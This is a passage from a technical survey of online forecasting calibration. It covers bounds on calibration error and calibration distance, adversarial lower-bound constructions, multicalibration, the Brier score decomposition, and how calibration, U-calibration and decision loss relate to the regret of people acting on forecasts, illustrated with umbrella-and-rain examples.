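Their proof also gives no practical procedure, because a real forecaster doesn't know e. Zhang's *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (July 2026) solved this problem. Zhang's forecaster runs the procedure of Dagan and colleagues with an estimate in place of e. A second layer, based on Blackwell's method, keeps the estimates close to the actual outcomes on average at each forecast value. The error from this layer stays small because the forecaster uses few distinct values.

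Zhang's algorithm is efficient in theory because it runs in polynomial time, on the order of T^(7/2) log T steps. For a million rounds, that is roughly 2 × 10²² steps, which would take about 600 years on a computer that performs a trillion steps per second. The hedging procedure of Foster and Hart therefore remains the practical choice.

In October 2026, Dai and Fishelson's *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, with an upper bound of order T^0.662942288. Their labeler works in two phases instead of four, which makes the constants easier to optimise and gives an ε of about 0.034. They also simplified the step from the game to the forecaster, which now runs on the order of log T games at once instead of (log T)². For the same ε, their version lowers the exponent almost twice as much as the earlier one. Like the proof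 by Dagan and colleagues, theirs relies on the minimax theorem and doesn't supply an efficient forecaster.

The improvement is tiny in practice. Ignoring constants, it reduces the bound for a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, and halving the bound would take about 10⁸¹ rounds. It matters in theory because it rules out T^(2/3) as the true rate. The true exponent is between 0.54389 and 0.662942288.

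### Calibration distance and the forecaster that achieves 2√T + 1

Calibration distance, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed, measures how far the forecasts are from the nearest perfectly calibrated sequence. Replacing each forecast with the frequency observed when the forecaster stated it produces a perfectly calibrated sequence. The total change in the forecasts equals the calibration error, so the calibration distance is never larger than that error.

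The forecasts can often be made calibrated with a smaller total change. In the ten-round record used earlier, the calibration error was 1.8, all of it from six forecasts. Four were 0.5, and three of those rounds ended in a 1. Two were 0.9, and one of those rounds ended in a 1. We can change the four forecasts of 0.5, and the 0.9 that preceded a 0, to 0.6, which is exactly right because three of these five rounds ended in a 1. We can then change the other 0.9 to 1. The total change is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the calibration distance is at most 0.8.

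*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024) proved that some randomised forecaster has an expected calibration distance of order √T, without constructing one. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) then gave a simple deterministic forecaster whose distance is at most 2√T + 1 on every sequence.

The interval forecasts of Gupta and Ramdas show where such a number can come from. Suppose a forecaster uses the values 0, 0.001, 0.002, and so on up to 1 for a million rounds. It keeps a private record that counts each round towards one of these values. In each round, it finds two neighbouring values such that the record contains at least as many 1s as the lower value implied and at most as many as the upper value implied. It publishes the lower value but, as Gupta and Ramdas do, counts the round towards whichever of the two is closer to the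 outcome. This moves the gap between the actual and implied number of 1s for that value towards zero, or past zero by no more than 1, so no gap in the private record ever exceeds 1.

There are 1,001 values, so the private forecasts can be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by at most 1,001 in total. The published forecasts differ from the private ones by at most 0.001 per round, or 1,000 in total. The calibration distance is therefore at most 2,001, which is 2√T + 1. Because this forecaster is deterministic, Dawid's adversary can still give it a large ordinary calibration error.

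### Ji and Gu's adversary

*On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* gives a forecaster whose calibration distance against fair coin flips is only of order (log T)^(3/2), or about 50 for a million rounds. Fair coin flips therefore don't show that √T is also the best possible rate for calibration distance.

This is because a forecaster can offset earlier errors by slightly changing its forecasts. Suppose there have been 100 more 1s than forecasts of 0.50 implied. The forecaster says 0.51 for the next 10,000 rounds, and the fair coin produces about 100 fewer 1s than those forecasts imply. Ordinary calibration error adds the two gaps, for a total of 200. Smooth calibration error gives forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51 weights that differ by at most 0.01, so together the gaps contribute at most about 1.

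An adversary who tosses fair coins and then freezes the outcome once the error is large can force a distance of order T^(1/3), which is only 100 for a million rounds. In November 2026, Ji and Gu raised this lower bound to order √T, with proof ideas that they partly developed with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Their adversary keeps track of S, the sum of all the outcomes minus the sum of all the forecasts. As long as S stays between −√T/3 and √T/3, the next outcome is 1 with probability

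q = ½ + λS, where λ = 3/(4√T).

Once S leaves that range, the adversary plays only 1s if S is positive and only 0s if S is negative, so S can never move back towards zero.

With a million rounds, the adversary freezes when S reaches 333 or −333. If S = 100, then q = 0.575. If the forecaster always forecasts q, S moves like a random walk and will probably reach one of those limits within the million rounds. To bring S down from 100, the forecaster has to say more than 0.575. But pushing S back toward zero in this way makes forecasts above one half consistently too high and, when S is negative, makes forecasts below one half consistently too low.

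Smooth calibration error can detect this pattern. Ji and Gu weight each round by ½ − p, where p is the forecast. They allow weights between −1 and 1, which changes the smooth calibration error by at most a factor of two. If the forecaster says 0.585 when q is 0.575, the average weighted error per round is −0.085 × −0.01 = 0.00085. With a fair coin, the same correction gives a forecast of 0.51 and an average weighted error of only −0.01 × −0.01 = 0.0001.

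The proof shows that the forecaster can't keep both S and the weighted error small. In each round before a freeze, the expected changes are:

- in S²: q(1 − q) + (q − p)² + 2S(q − p)
- in the total weighted error: (q − p)² − λS(q − p)

The forecaster shrinks S by making S(q − p) negative, which increases the weighted error. Multiplying the first line by λ/2 and adding it to the second cancels the terms with S(q − p) and leaves at least λq(1 − q)/2. Since q stays between ¼ and ¾, this is at least 3λ/32 per round, or about 70 over a million rounds, whatever the forecaster does. Changing the weights slightly, to 1 − p when S is positive and −p when it is negative, adds |S|/2 to the weighted error, which more than offsets the part that comes from S². The smooth calibration error therefore averages at least 70 if the adversary never freezes, and is at least 333 if the adversary does freeze. Allowing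 for both possibilities, Ji and Gu prove that every forecaster has an expected smooth calibration error of at least (9/155)√T, or 58 for a million rounds.

The lower bound on smooth calibration error also gives one for calibration distance. Changing one forecast by a small amount changes any permitted weighted sum by at most twice that amount, and a perfectly calibrated record has a smooth calibration error of zero. The distance is therefore at least half the smooth calibration error, or 29 in this example. The lower and upper bounds both grow like √T, but for a million rounds the best guarantee could be anywhere between 29 and 2,001.

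An oblivious adversary can force the same error by simulating the whole game beforehand, using the forecaster's average prediction in each round in place of its random draw. Randomising doesn't help the forecaster, because the weighted sums in the proof are convex functions of the forecasts. Their average over random forecasts is therefore at least as large as their value at the average forecasts. This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary calibration error, where randomising helps a great deal, so Dagan and colleagues needed a different construction.

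### Calibration within many groups

A forecaster can be calibrated overall but badly calibrated on, say, days after rain. Multicalibration requires a low calibration error within each of several groups of rounds, and the multicalibration error is the largest calibration error in any group. Whether a round belongs to a group may depend on the context, meaning what the forecaster knows before the round, and in the general version also on the forecast. Known algorithms keep the multicalibration error to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, even when the number of groups grows like a power of T.

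*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that no forecaster can do better in general, even with three groups that don't overlap. In the proof, the context reveals the true probability x of each outcome. These probabilities cycle through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between ¼ and ¾, which for a million rounds means 100 values that each come up 10,000 times. The groups depend on how far the forecast is from x:

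- forecasts above x by at least a small margin
- forecasts below x by at least that margin
- forecasts within the margin

A forecaster who always states x exactly has, by chance, about 38 too many or too few 1s at each value, or about 3,800 in total, all in the third group. A forecaster who tries to cover up these errors has to move away from x. High forecasts then fall in the first group and low forecasts in the second. Within each of those groups the errors have the same sign on average, so they add up instead of cancelling. The margin is of order T^(−1/3), so a forecaster who moves away from x in a fixed fraction of rounds also has an error of order T^(2/3).

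Multicalibration is therefore strictly harder than ordinary calibration, for which forecasters can beat T^(2/3). This separation doesn't hold for a fixed number of groups that depend only on the context. Three such groups form at most eight combinations, and a forecaster can run a separate calibrated procedure for each one, which multiplies the error by a constant. But if the number of context-based groups grows like (log T)³, the paper again proves a lower bound of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

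### What the rates mean for choosing a benchmark

The difference in rates matters most to forecasters with few rounds. Ignoring constants, a forecaster needs about 10,000 rounds to guarantee regret of 0.01 per round under absolute loss. To guarantee a calibration error of 0.01 per round, it needs at least about 24,000 rounds, and the best known upper bound guarantees this only after about 860,000. At one forecast a day, these would take about 27, 66 and 2,350 years. So someone who wants a worst-case guarantee soon has a reason to prefer regret.

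The two errors are hard to compare, though, because they are in different units. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 values equally often over a million rounds, and each value is 0.01 away from the observed frequency. Its calibration error is 10,000, but replacing every value with that frequency would have lowered its total squared loss by only 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. A calibration error at the T^(2/3) rate is therefore quite small when measured in squared loss. Regret also depends on the loss. Under squared loss, the bound on regret against a fixed number of experts doesn't grow with T.

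Much of the gap also arises because calibration error is sensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts. Smooth calibration error and calibration distance avoid this problem, and both have the same √T rate as regret. So does U-calibration, a requirement designed for people who act on forecasts. When small differences between forecasts don't matter, a deterministic forecaster can achieve a form of calibration at the same rate as low regret.

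A fast rate doesn't make a benchmark useful, because a forecaster can have low regret and still forecast badly if all the experts are poor. The lower bounds also don't describe ordinary conditions. They rely on an adversary who chooses each coin to stop the forecaster from correcting earlier errors, and a weather service faces no such adversary. If its events behave like independent tosses of a coin with a known probability, it can forecast that probability every day, and its calibration error will grow only like √T.

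## Forecasts that meet one benchmark and fail the other

Regret and calibration error have different units, so they are hard to compare directly. Under squared loss, however, the Brier score splits into two parts, one of which measures both miscalibration and a kind of regret.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take the rounds in which the forecaster said p. Suppose there are n of them and a fraction f ended in a 1. Each error y − p is the sum of y − f and f − p. Squaring and adding over the n rounds gives

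Σ(y − p)² = Σ(y − f)² + n(f − p)².

The cross term, 2(f − p)Σ(y − f), is zero because the outcomes in the group average f. The first sum on the right is n times the variance of the outcomes, f(1 − f). Adding up all the groups and dividing by T gives

B = K + R,

where B is the Brier score, K is the calibration score, and R is the refinement score, the average variance of outcomes among rounds that received the same forecast. R is low when the forecasts sort events well. Foster and Hart credit this decomposition to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972).

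The ten-round record used earlier splits as follows:

| Forecast | Rounds | Frequency of 1s | Squared loss | Rounds × variance | Rounds × squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Total | 10 | | 2.57 | 2.00 | 0.57 |

Dividing by ten gives B = 0.257, R = 0.2 and K = 0.057.

### The calibration score is a regret

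If the forecaster had kept the same groups but said q instead of p throughout one of them, the loss in that group would have been nf(1 − f) + n(f − q)², which is smallest at q = f. R is therefore the lowest Brier score that any relabelling of the forecasts can reach, and K is how much the best relabelling would lower the score. Over T rounds, the total reduction T × K is the forecaster's swap regret under squared loss, provided that each forecast can be replaced by any number from 0 to 1. In the ten-round record, replacing 0.5 with 0.75 and 0.9 with 0.5 would have reduced the total loss by 0.57.

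In *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026) state the identity group by group, in which each group's contribution to T × K is the forecaster's regret against the best constant forecast for that group's rounds. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that the decomposition holds for every proper scoring rule, each with its own versions of K and R.

A calibrated forecaster therefore always has low regret against constant forecasts, because replacing every forecast with the same number, such as 0.4, is one of the relabellings. The converse is false, because a forecaster can match the best constant forecast and still do much worse than a relabelling that replaces different forecasts with different numbers.

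A general bound on swap regret gave a calibration error of order T^(4/5) earlier, but squared loss allows a better rate. Fishelson, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Full Swap Regret and Discretized Calibration*, run a separate learning procedure for each forecast value on a grid. Each procedure proposes a replacement for its value, and the forecaster draws from a probability distribution that these replacements leave unchanged. Under squared loss, each procedure's regret grows only like the logarithm of T, so a grid of about T^(1/3) values keeps total swap regret to about T^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. This corresponds to a calibration error of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, these rates give a swap regret of 100 and a calibration error of 10,000. Fishelson and colleagues count each round towards every value in proportion to its probability, so their bound does not include random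 variation from drawing the forecasts.

### Rain on alternate days

An earlier example compared two forecasters on days that alternate between rain and no rain, one who says 100% and 0% in turn and one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart add a third, who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones. Over 1,000 days that start with rain, their scores are:

| Forecasts on odd and even days | K | R | B |
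|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of the days. But all 1,000 days are in one group with variance ¼, so its total squared loss is 250. The forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days separates them perfectly, so R = 0. Each forecast is off by 0.25 from the observed frequency, so K = 0.25² = 1/16. This forecaster has a calibration error of 250, but its total squared loss is 62.5, a quarter of the calibrated forecaster's.

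R depends only on how the forecasts group the days. A forecaster who forecast a 0% chance of rain before every rainy day and 100% before every dry one would also have R = 0, but K and B would both be 1, the worst possible value.

The forecaster who always says 50% has no regret against constant forecasts but a regret of 250 against the forecaster who says 100% and 0%. Calibration does not prevent this regret, because replacing every 50% with another number only produces another constant forecast.

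### A late change in the weather

The running average of past outcomes has low regret against constants on every sequence. Foster and Hart's working gives an exact formula. Under squared loss, the regret against the best constant is

Σ (error in round i)² / i.

An error in round i adds its square divided by i to the regret, so the total over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T, or about 7.9 for 1,000 rounds.

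Foster and Kakade point out in *Calibration via Regression* that this guarantees little if the weather changes late. Suppose 500 zeros are followed by 500 ones, and the first forecast, with no past outcomes to average, is 0. The forecaster loses nothing on the zeros. On the kth of the ones, it forecasts (k − 1)/(499 + k). After 100 ones its forecast is still only 17%, and in the last round it is just under 50%.

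The loss on the ones is 500² × (1/500² + 1/501² + … + 1/999²), which is about 250.4. The best constant, 0.5, loses 250, so the regret is about 0.4. The errors themselves add up to

500 × (1/500 + 1/501 + … + 1/999) ≈ 347.

The forecasts imply 153 ones in total, and there were 500.

The forecaster could have cut its total loss to about 1 by relabelling its forecasts, using 1 whenever the running average was above zero and 1/501 whenever it was zero. Its swap regret is therefore about 249.4, compared with an external regret of 0.4.

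Every nonzero error has the same sign, so giving all forecasts a weight of 1 also produces a smooth calibration error of 347. The large calibration error therefore doesn't come from splitting the rounds into tiny groups, even though almost every forecast on the ones is a different number. By Foster and Kakade's argument, this error also means lost accuracy. Adding a constant β to every forecast changes the total loss by −2β × 347 + 1,000β², so β = 0.347 reduces the loss by 120, almost half.

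Foster and Hart's hedging procedure would have done far better on this sequence. If it can forecast 0, 0.1, …, 1 and tries unused values in increasing order, it forecasts 0 until the first 1 occurs. It then forecasts 0.1, 0.2 and so on, for one round each, until it reaches 1, where it stays. Its total squared loss is 3.85 and its calibration error is 5.5.

Calibration at the end of the run is a much weaker requirement than calibration at every stopping point. Forecasting 0.5 in all 1,000 rounds would give a final calibration error of zero and a loss of 250, almost the same as the running average's loss. But the calibration error after 500 rounds would have been 250, so this forecaster would fail the stronger requirement.

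### An adversary who contradicts every forecast

Suppose the running average, this time with a first forecast of 0.5, faces Dawid's adversary, who plays 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. The outcomes then alternate, starting with 0. In odd rounds the forecast is 0.5. In even rounds it is 0, 1/3, 2/5, 3/7 and so on, rising towards 0.5.

Over 1,000 rounds, the forecaster's loss is 500 × 0.25 = 125 on the odd rounds and about 127.4 on the even rounds, for a total of about 252.4. The best constant forecast has a loss of 250, so the regret is about 2.4.

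The calibration error is about 502, just above the T/2 that this adversary can force on any deterministic forecaster. The forecaster said 0.5 in 500 rounds and the event never happened in them, which contributes 250. Each even-round forecast appears only once and the event always happened, so their gaps add up to about 252. Replacing every 0.5 with 0 and every other forecast with 1 would have made the forecasts perfect, so R = 0 and the swap regret is the entire loss of 252.4.

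The smooth calibration error is only about 2.7. Most of the even-round forecasts are very close to 0.5 and must have nearly the same weight, so the errors of about +½ and −½ cancel. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* gives an even simpler forecaster for this adversary, one that predicts 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. Over 1,000 days, its calibration error is about 500 and its smooth calibration error is about 0.05.

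### Which of these failures matter

The table gives totals over 1,000 rounds.

| Outcomes | Forecasts | Squared loss | Regret against the best constant | Swap regret (T × K) | Calibration error | Smooth calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 50% | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | 75% and 25% | 62.5 | −187.5 | 62.5 | 250 | 62.5 |
| 500 zeros, then 500 ones | running average | 250.4 | 0.4 | 249.4 | 347 | 347 |
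| Chosen by Dawid's adversary | running average | 252.4 | 2.4 | 252.4 | 502 | 2.7 |

When the outcome alternates daily, the forecaster who always says 50% has missed the pattern, and the one who alternates between 75% and 25% has found it but is too timid. Foster and Hart think the second mistake is more embarrassing for a statistician. People don't blame a forecaster for missing a clever new predictor, but they will ask why it never looked at its own forecasts if tripling or cubing them would have improved them. The timid forecaster is still more useful. Its mistake adds 62.5 to its loss, and anyone with its record can correct it, but nobody can recover the pattern from a constant forecast.

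The running average is badly calibrated on the late change under either definition of calibration. Its regret is low because it is compared only with constant forecasts, none of which does well on a sequence that changes halfway. An expert who repeats the last outcome would have lost only 1. Combining that expert with the running average using Vovk's aggregating algorithm would have kept the total loss below 1.4.

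A forecaster can have low regret against a narrow set of alternatives and still be miscalibrated, even when the data are random. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising logarithmic loss. In half of the cases the event doesn't happen, and a measurement x is spread evenly between −3 and 1. In the other half it happens, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The event therefore never happens when x is below −1, happens half the time between −1 and 1, and always happens above 1. The best S-shaped curve has no regret against any other S-shaped curve, but it forecasts about 76% at x = 0.8, where the true probability is 50%. Changing forecasts below 19% to 0%, forecasts above 81% to 100% and everything in between to 50% would make every forecast equal the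 true probability.

Against Dawid's adversary, the running average's huge calibration error comes mostly from the sharp definition, which treats 0.499 and 0.5 as different forecasts. The running average's loss is also nearly as low as possible. This adversary makes every forecast miss by at least one half, so any deterministic forecaster loses at least 250 in 1,000 rounds. The swap regret of 252.4 is a reduction in loss that nobody could have achieved, because the adversary would have responded to the relabelled forecasts with different outcomes.

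Błasiok and colleagues connect smooth calibration error to relabelling in which the correction can change no faster than the forecast. If the smooth error is s per round, the best such correction saves between s² and 2s per round under squared loss. In the late-change example, the lower bound over 1,000 rounds is s² × 1,000 = 120, which equals the saving from adding a constant. Against Dawid's adversary, such corrections could save at most about 5 of the 252.

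A forecaster can also be smoothly calibrated while making errors that matter. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* describes 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, of which 10 were rainy, and 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%, of which 80 were rainy. Overall it rained on 30% of the days, so the forecaster is smoothly calibrated. If the weather ignores the forecasts and the pattern persists, a reader who notices the last digit can forecast 5% and 80% instead, which would have cut the total squared loss over the 300 days from 63 to 25.5. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* that the loss from ignoring such small differences can be even greater under other proper scoring rules. A large calibration error with a small smooth error is therefore harmless when the outcomes react to the last digit, as they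 do with Dawid's adversary, but not when that digit helps predict the weather.

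## What each guarantee gives someone who acts on the forecasts

Suppose the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella costs you $1, and getting soaked without one costs you $10. If the chance of rain is q, leaving the umbrella at home costs 10q dollars on average, so carrying it is cheaper whenever q is above 10%. Someone who takes the forecasts at face value therefore carries the umbrella when the forecast is at least 10%.

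### How a decision becomes a scoring rule

| Forecast | Action | Cost if it rains | Cost if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | leave the umbrella | $10 | $0 |
| 10% or more | carry the umbrella | $1 | $1 |

The table gives a penalty for every combination of forecast and outcome, which makes it a scoring rule. The rule is proper because the owner chooses the best action for the stated probability, so stating the true probability leads to the lowest expected cost. If the chance of rain is really 30%, a forecast of 30% leads to an expected cost of $1, and a forecast of 5% leads to an expected cost of $3.

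Foster and Hart call this the scoring rule that the decision problem induces, and they note that every proper scoring rule arises in this way. The Brier score, for example, comes from the problem of choosing a number between 0 and 1 when the loss is the squared distance between that number and the outcome.

The umbrella rule penalizes errors very differently from the Brier score. Forecasts of 30% and 95% cost the owner the same amount, because the owner carries the umbrella either way. But on a rainy day, a forecast of 9.9% costs $9 more than one of 10.1%, because the owner leaves the umbrella at home.

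### Calibration limits everyone's regret

A decision maker's regret is how much more they would have earned by sticking to the best single action throughout. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that this regret is at most four times the calibration error whenever the payoff in each round lies between −1 and 1.

To see why, take the n rounds with forecast p, and let f be the fraction of them in which the event happened. Let A be the best action if the probability is p, and B the best action if it is f. The average payoff of a fixed action is a linear function of the probability. Because payoffs lie between −1 and 1, moving the probability from p to f changes that average by at most 2|p − f|. Therefore:

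- B earns at most 2|p − f| more at f than at p.
- At p, B earns no more than A.
- A earns at most 2|p − f| more at p than at f.

So playing B instead of A would have gained at most 4|p − f| per round, or 4n|p − f| over the n rounds, which is four times what these rounds contribute to the calibration error. Summing over all forecast values, the gain from choosing the best action separately for each value is at most four times the calibration error. A single fixed action can't gain more than that, so the same limit applies to regret.

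The factor of 4 is the smallest that works for everyone. Someone who must bet $1 on one of two outcomes at even odds will lose $1 per round instead of winning $1 if the forecast is always just under 50% and the event always happens. Their regret is $2 per round and the gap between forecast and frequency is just over 0.5, so the ratio is just under 4.

By the same reasoning, the umbrella owner's regret is at most $10 times the calibration error. Hart's minimax forecaster has an expected calibration error of at most 10,000 over a million days, so the owner's expected regret from acting on its forecasts is at most 10 cents a day. The forecaster needs no information about the owner, including what umbrellas or wet clothes cost.

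### Why a good Brier score is not enough

Suppose it rains on 500 of 1,000 days. A forecaster says only 0% or 100%, and is right on 80% of both the rainy and the dry days. Its total squared loss is 200, compared with 250 for always saying 50%, the best constant forecast, so its regret against constant forecasts is −50.

An umbrella owner who follows this forecaster leaves the umbrella at home on 500 days and gets soaked on 100 of them, which costs $1,000. Carrying it on the other 500 days costs $500, for a total of $1,500, compared with $1,000 for carrying it every day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove the same point with a bet at nine-to-one odds.

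The forecaster is overconfident. When it says 0%, it rains 20% of the time, which is often enough to justify an umbrella that costs $1 to carry. People who find umbrellas more of a nuisance get different results:

| Cost of carrying | Carries when the chance of rain is at least | Total cost following the forecasts | Best fixed action | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 10% | $1,500 | always carry, $1,000 | $500 |
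| $3 | 30% | $2,500 | always carry, $3,000 | −$500 |
| $5 | 50% | $3,500 | either, $5,000 | −$1,500 |
| $7 | 70% | $4,500 | never carry, $5,000 | −$500 |
| $9 | 90% | $5,500 | never carry, $5,000 | $500 |

The forecasts help everyone whose threshold lies between 20% and 80% and harm everyone outside that range. If getting soaked costs $1 instead of $10, regret under the Brier score is twice the average regret over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Here the average is −25, so the Brier regret is −50. Brier regret can therefore be negative even when people with extreme thresholds lose a lot.

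Replacing the Brier score with another score doesn't solve the problem. Kleinberg and colleagues show that for any bounded proper scoring rule, some sequence of forecasts has zero regret under that rule but regret that grows in proportion to T under another.

### U-calibration

Kleinberg and colleagues measure forecasts by their U-calibration error, which is the largest regret under any proper scoring rule with penalties between −1 and 1. Every decision problem induces a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster with low U-calibration error gives low regret to every decision maker with bounded payoffs.

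The definition involves infinitely many scoring rules, but it is enough to check people with two actions and one threshold, like the umbrella owner. Suppose a commuter can walk unprotected, which costs $10 if it rains, carry a flimsy umbrella, which costs $1 plus another $5 if it rains, or take a taxi for $4. Walking is best below 20%, the umbrella between 20% and 60%, and the taxi above 60%. This commuter's costs are exactly the combined costs of two simpler people:

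- One pays $1 for protection or $5 if caught in the rain, and has a threshold of 20%.
- The other pays $3 for protection or $5 if caught in the rain, and has a threshold of 60%.

At a forecast of 40%, the first person buys protection and the second doesn't, so together they pay $1, plus $5 if it rains, the same as a commuter with the flimsy umbrella. The commuter's regret is the sum of these two people's regrets. Any bounded decision problem splits this way, at least approximately, and the largest regret among people with one threshold is always at least half the U-calibration error.

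Kleinberg and colleagues also give a forecaster whose expected U-calibration error is of order √T against an oblivious adversary. It forecasts the average m of the n past outcomes plus some random noise, so that

probability that the forecast is at most v = 1 / (1 + e^(−2n(v − m)/√T)).

After n rounds, the forecast falls within √T/n of the average about 76% of the time. With T = 10,000, that margin is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and about 0.011 after 9,000.

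Under the formula, a person with threshold v who follows the noisy forecasts chooses "carry" and "leave" with the same probabilities as if they had run exponential weights on those two options, knowing their own costs. This holds for every v at once. By the regret bound for exponential weights, the umbrella owner's expected regret over 10,000 days is at most about $600, or 6 cents a day.

### Miscalibrated forecasts that still give low regret

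A forecaster can guarantee U-calibration error at the √T rate, but none can guarantee calibration error that low, so some forecasts must have low U-calibration error without being calibrated. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of forecasting the running average on a sequence that changes halfway.

The earlier version has 500 dry days followed by 500 rainy ones, and a calibration error of 347. The umbrella owner gets soaked on the first 56 rainy days, before the forecast reaches 10%, and carries the umbrella on the other 444, for a total cost of $560 + $444 = $1,004. Always carrying the umbrella would have cost $1,000, so the regret is only $4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that regret per round tends to zero for every threshold on this kind of sequence.

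The running average has no such guarantee in general. Dawid's adversary makes it rain only when the forecast is below 50%. Over 1,000 days against this adversary, an owner who values the nuisance of carrying an umbrella at $5 and getting soaked at $10 carries it on the 500 dry days and gets soaked on the 500 rainy ones, which costs $7,500. Always carrying the umbrella or never carrying it would have cost $5,000. The running average has low regret under squared loss and low smooth calibration error here, but these don't prevent the owner's loss.

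Every deterministic forecaster has this weakness, including those that guarantee smooth or continuous calibration. Those guarantees are for people who react gradually to forecasts, but the umbrella owner switches abruptly at a threshold, and anyone who does that needs a forecaster that randomises.

### When calibration becomes necessary

Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if every decision maker with bounded utility has no regret, meaning that their average regret per round tends to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues use a different definition of regret, under which they find that calibration isn't necessary for low regret.

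For Kleinberg and colleagues, the alternative is one fixed action in every round. For Foster and Hart, it is any rule that assigns an action to each forecast value. A decision maker may look back and conclude, for example, that 3% should have meant "carry" and 40% should have meant "leave". Ordinary swap regret lies in between, because it only allows replacing one action with another throughout. The umbrella owner who followed the running average has all three kinds of regret:

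| Alternative | Total cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner did | $1,004 | |
| Best single action: always carry | $1,000 | $4 |
| Best replacement for each action: carry instead of leaving | $1,000 | $4 |
| Best action for each forecast value: leave at 0%, carry at anything above 0% | $509 | $495 |

Ordinary swap regret is low because it groups the 500 dry days and the 56 soakings together as days without an umbrella. The owner goes without one whether the forecast is 0% or 5%, so grouping days by action loses the difference between those forecasts.

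Foster and Hart's proof uses the fact that the calibration score K is a kind of regret under squared loss. They show that any decision maker's average regret against all rules from forecasts to actions equals the calibration score computed with the scoring rule their decision induces. For a bounded decision maker, that score is at most a constant times √K, so everyone's regret tends to zero when K does. Conversely, a decision maker whose loss is the squared distance between a chosen number and the outcome has a regret of exactly K, so if everyone's regret tends to zero, K must too.

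Kleinberg and colleagues use the same person to show that calibration is necessary for low swap regret too. Anyone who takes a different action for each forecast value can make every replacement that Foster and Hart allow. A forecaster who must serve everyone therefore faces the same requirement under either definition.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that the kind of regret that matters to a forecaster's audience depends on who controls the outcomes. An opponent can exploit a player who has only low external regret, if the opponent knows how that player acts, in ways that low swap regret prevents. Calibration is therefore worth demanding in forecasts of a rival's moves. For events such as the weather, the researchers find it "not obvious" that calibrated forecasts are any better than U-calibrated ones.

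In the example where the weather changes late, the owner spent almost twice as much as necessary, even though the weather doesn't react to anybody. With Foster and Hart's hedging procedure, which forecasts at least 10% from the second rainy day on, the owner would have spent $509. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this saving, since forecasting 50% every day would have been perfectly calibrated but cost the owner $1,000.

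### Measuring calibration by its cost to decision makers

A large calibration error may cost decision makers very little. The earlier forecaster used 100 values equally often over a million days, and each value was 0.01 away from the observed frequency. Its calibration error was therefore 10,000, and the general bound allows the umbrella owner to lose up to $100,000. But the errors lead to a wrong decision only when the forecast and the frequency lie on opposite sides of 10%. If the values are 0.005, 0.015 and so on, this can happen only at 0.095 and 0.105. A wrong choice at these values costs 5 cents a day on 20,000 days, or at most $1,000.

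*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) therefore proposes the calibration decision loss. As Gopalan and Hu explain it, one calculates how much more a decision maker would have earned in a given decision problem if the forecasts had been calibrated by replacing each one with the frequency of the event on the occasions when that forecast was made. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), decisions with a single threshold are again enough to determine the loss up to a constant factor. In the example, the loss is at most 200 over the million days, or 0.0002 per day.

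Averaged over rounds, the calibration decision loss ranges from the square of the calibration error to twice that error. So when one is low, the other is too, as Foster and Hart's theorem implies, but the two can shrink at very different rates. Hu and Wu give an efficient forecaster whose expected calibration decision loss is of order (log T)/√T per round, or √T log T in total. For large enough T, no forecaster can guarantee a total calibration error that low.

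This removes most of the apparent advantage of U-calibration. A forecaster can protect every decision maker against the stronger kind of regret at almost the same rate as against the weaker kind, as long as it measures errors by the losses they cause decision makers rather than by their size.

### One forecast for many users

Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, showed that a forecaster can keep every user's swap regret growing at a rate close to √T, even if its calibration error grows faster. They look at groups of forecasts that lead to the same action.

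For a yes-or-no event, the forecasts that lead a user to a given action always form an interval. For example, a user might leave the umbrella at home whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 10%. If the forecasts on those days add up to roughly the number of those days when it rained, then it rained on less than about 10% of them, and leaving the umbrella at home was right on average.

The forecaster doesn't know anyone's thresholds, so it keeps the total error small on every interval at once. An algorithm by Noarov and colleagues keeps the total error on each interval to order √T, ignoring logarithms. A grid of 1,000 values has about 500,000 intervals, but the error bound depends on that number only through its logarithm. The umbrella owner's regret depends on only two of these errors, one for each action. The calibration error adds up a separate error for every forecast value, so it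 can be much larger.

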